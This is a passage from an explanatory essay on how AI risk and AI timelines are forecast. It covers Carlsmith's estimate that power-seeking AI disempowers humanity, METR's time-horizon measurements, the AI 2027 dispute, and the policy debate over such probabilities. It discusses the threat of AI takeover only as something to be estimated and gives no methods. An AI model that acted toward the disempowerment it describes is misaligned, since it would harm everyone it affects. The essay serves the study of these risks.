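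If each of Carlsmith's probabilities were 0.1 lower, their product would be 1.6%. If each were 0.1 higher, with the last capped at 1, it would be 12.7%, almost eight times as much. Another analyst could accept all of Carlsmith's reasons for his figures and still write 30% or 50% where he wrote 40%. Green had made this complaint about Kahn, whose death tolls for a "likely" war differed by a factor of 45. Carlsmith made more careful claims than Kahn. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and said he gave them mostly because a phrase like "significant risk" would make it harder to disagree productively.

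Dividing the estimate into premises lets readers correct it. Someone in 2026 who is sure that such systems will be feasible by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, raising the total to 7.9%. If she is also sure about the incentives, the total rises to 9.9%. The third, fourth and fifth premises are much harder to check, because they depend on how future systems will behave and how well people will respond.

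Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argued that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude. He put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thought it was more likely than not below 3%. But a government deciding how much to spend on safety can't ignore the smaller chance that the risk is much higher. If it thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the middle value is 1%, but the average, which determines the expected loss, is 3.7%.

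### Premises that depend on each other

Conditional probabilities are meant to prevent the mistake Kahn's group made by leaving out interactions. The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, so the second figure should account for any interaction between the events.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps works only if the analyst revises each estimate on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and Carlsmith warned that people may find that difficult. Suppose an analyst thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three safeguards has an 80% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Each safeguard therefore has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying the three figures gives a 12.5% chance that all of them fail. But if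 the first one fails, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance that the second fails rises to 68%. If that fails too, the third has a 76% chance of failing. The correct chance that all three fail is therefore 26%, more than twice the first answer.

The number of steps can also distort the result. Someone who never likes to give any step more than 90% will give a scenario with six nearly certain steps a probability of 53%. If he divides the same scenario into twelve nearly certain steps, he will give it 28%.

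A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith's forum post asking for feedback, raised a different objection, that Carlsmith seemed to treat the probability of his six-step path as the whole probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith grants in the report that multiplying the six probabilities gives a lower bound, since someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. But he also wrote that he would feel much less worried if even one premise turned out to be false.

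These errors would make an estimate too low. Carlsmith noted that his could instead be too high, because the people he talked to most about the subject were "*heavily* selected" for being worried about it. He tried to allow for this but could not measure how much they had influenced him. Brodie had complained of a similar small circle among the strategists.

### What METR measures

Forecasts of when AI will reach a certain level have more data behind them, much of it from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has an AI model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon fails at about half of the tasks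 that take an expert two hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that AI models' time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

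METR can count an AI's successes directly, but some of the human times are guesses because people haven't completed every task. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated an earlier METR analysis with this uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from each other. The trend also depends on which tasks are used, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 with a new set of tasks.

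It is also unclear how much harder a longer task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, which makes it hard to say whether AI is improving exponentially.

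Models do worse when success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

To turn these measurements into a date, a forecaster has to choose how long a horizon AI needs to replace a programmer or a researcher, and METR's data can't show which threshold is right. If horizons start at 27 hours in November 2026 and double every 3.6 months, they reach a working month (160 hours) in August 2027, a working year (2,000 hours) in autumn 2028 and three working years in March 2029.

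### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before founding the AI Futures Project, which produced it. Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors knew of no good scenarios that plausibly followed events all the way through. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, with median dates somewhat later.

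The computational physicist titotal criticised the timeline model behind the story in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), particularly its "superexponential" option, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, an infinite number of doublings takes only 50 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite.

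As titotal pointed out, the starting level of AI makes surprisingly little difference under the superexponential curve. With ordinary exponential growth and a five-month doubling time, an AI with a one-hour horizon takes 55 months to reach a horizon of about a working year, while one with a one-minute horizon takes 85. With the superexponential curve, they take 34 and 42 months, so starting with a horizon one-sixtieth as long adds only eight months. He also objected that the curve fitted past progress poorly.

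The forecasters did have a reason to expect the doublings to speed up. An AI that can do a one-year project may need few new skills to do a two-year one. Ajeya Cotra of METR develops a similar idea in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She observes that people can usually divide a month of software work into smaller pieces, but not an hour of debugging. An AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size, though she doubts this would fully work. Her argument makes some acceleration plausible, but it gives no reason to choose 10% over 3% or 20%.

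Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before publication and released an improved model in June 2025, but titotal thought most of his objections still applied. The forecasters replied that their model was the least bad one available, and that publishing it let others see and criticise their reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the criticism but defends using imperfect models. Its author had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code.

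titotal had about 300 lines of code to examine, so he could change an assumption and see how the forecast date changed. Green could not have done this with Kahn's study. The shape of the forecast's curve was still a judgement, though.

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the model and revised its inputs several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One change was that he now thought AI would need to master tasks one year long, rather than three. If the task length AI can handle doubles every four months, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon corresponded to automated coding, or whether any finite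 one did. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

### The forecast for 2027

The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and said anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). The same calculation with METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4.

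Lifland and colleagues now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could rely on only one of the two. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

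Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The forecasters responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and these gave a median date of February 2027. This is a legitimate way to use new evidence, but it assumes that the estimate is right. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 50% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. Someone who began with a 4% probability should then raise it to only about 29%. The forecasters evidently trusted METR more than their own model, which may be reasonable, but they had not worked out why the model had failed.

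Simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods start from evidence about the same company. Outsiders can't check much of that evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

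Mowshowitz was more persuaded. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Tom Davidson, who built one of the simple models, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the findings strongly supported earlier automation of AI research but only moderately supported runaway acceleration afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still slow researchers down.

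In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At 80% success, extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The difference is too large to dismiss, but Naam acknowledges several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If a quarter were impossible, even a perfect AI would succeed on only 75% of the company's tasks and could not reach the 80% mark.

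### A panel that expects 2050

Other forecasters expect a much slower transition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). The institute asked about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

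People often quote these dates without the condition. The experts gave a 25% chance of its happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it happens at all. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% only after 2050.

The panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic, so it might give earlier dates now. But the AI Futures Project gives about even odds that AI will beat top experts before 2028, and that is a harder milestone than the panel's. Differences in wording can't explain a gap of more than twenty years. The two groups have seen much of the same public data, but they disagree about whether recent progress in software will continue and spread to other work.

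| Estimate | What people measured | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | AI success rates, and human times on tasks that people finished | Human times on tasks that nobody finished |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Benchmark scores of its models | AI's share of the acceleration |
| AI Futures Project's dates | Trends in benchmarks and in reported speed-ups | The level AI must reach, and whether growth will speed up |
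| Forecasting Research Institute's dates | The panel's opinions | The dates themselves |
| Carlsmith's 5% | None of the six probabilities | All six |

### Forecasts that have come due

Some earlier forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 forecasters (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove much, since something with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, but it does favour the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 3.7.

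The institute's 2026 panel was also too cautious about the near future. Experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR measured one of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. This is a reason to give less weight to the panel's later dates, though even someone who forecasts software benchmarks well could be wrong about when AI will outperform accountants and lawyers.

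In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed the AI Futures Project's own forecasts. They found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later data raised this to about 75%. In November the group calculated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both results can be true because the first covers a mixture of measures and the second covers only one, but readers need to know which one a forecaster is using when claiming to have been right.

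Kokotajlo's reputation owes much to a 2021 essay about the years up to 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that it read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years, but he co-wrote *AI 2027* and was not a neutral judge. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI forecasts moving later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

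Cotra's experience shows that even a precise forecast can be hard to score. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. She decided that her forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast. But METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so her correction may have been less mistaken than it looks.

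### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, from a reliable theory, or from personal judgement backed by a good record. An astronomer can combine the physics of asteroids with records of thousands of small impacts, but AI forecasters have no comparable cases or theory. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other in the 2022 tournament, but the median expert still gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%.

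Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill at judging very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%, so he would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. If they are right, a long record of predicting other things can't make up for the lack of a record of catastrophes, the same lack that led Rapoport to object to probabilities of nuclear war.

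Their political argument resembles Green's. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them an explanation, and they don't think a forecaster's hunch is enough. They also suspect that the people who make these forecasts were already unusually worried about AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that data on deaths from present AI would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but would be very weak evidence about the future systems that people fear.

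Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful, including for policy. Forecasters have good evidence that explicit numbers help people find mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade *AI 2027* because it made many falsifiable predictions. When the Forecasting Research Institute misreported a survey question in *Introducing LEAP*, critics noticed and the institute corrected the error.

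This defence works well for forecasts of task lengths and mathematics competitions, but poorly for Carlsmith's 40% chance that harmful power-seeking would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. If that happened, it would be too late to correct the estimate, and if it didn't, the outcome would fit 40% almost as well as 4%. A forecaster's success with task lengths and competitions is a good reason to trust their dates for automated coding, but a much weaker reason to trust their probability of catastrophe.

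Governments can act on the risk without relying on a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends other ways of expressing uncertainty when there is little evidence. As with Kahn's radiation meters, the right decision may also be the same across the whole plausible range. Suppose an audit scheme would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and is worth its cost if it lowers that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. It is then worthwhile if the risk is 1% or more, which covers the whole range of 1.6% to 12.7% found by varying Carlsmith's figures. A long pause that halved the risk but cost twenty times as much would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 4%, so a government would need to know where in the range the risk lay. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, neither policy would be worth its cost for the reduction in risk alone. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer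 policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, which the audits would do only if they had other benefits, such as catching fraud or security flaws.
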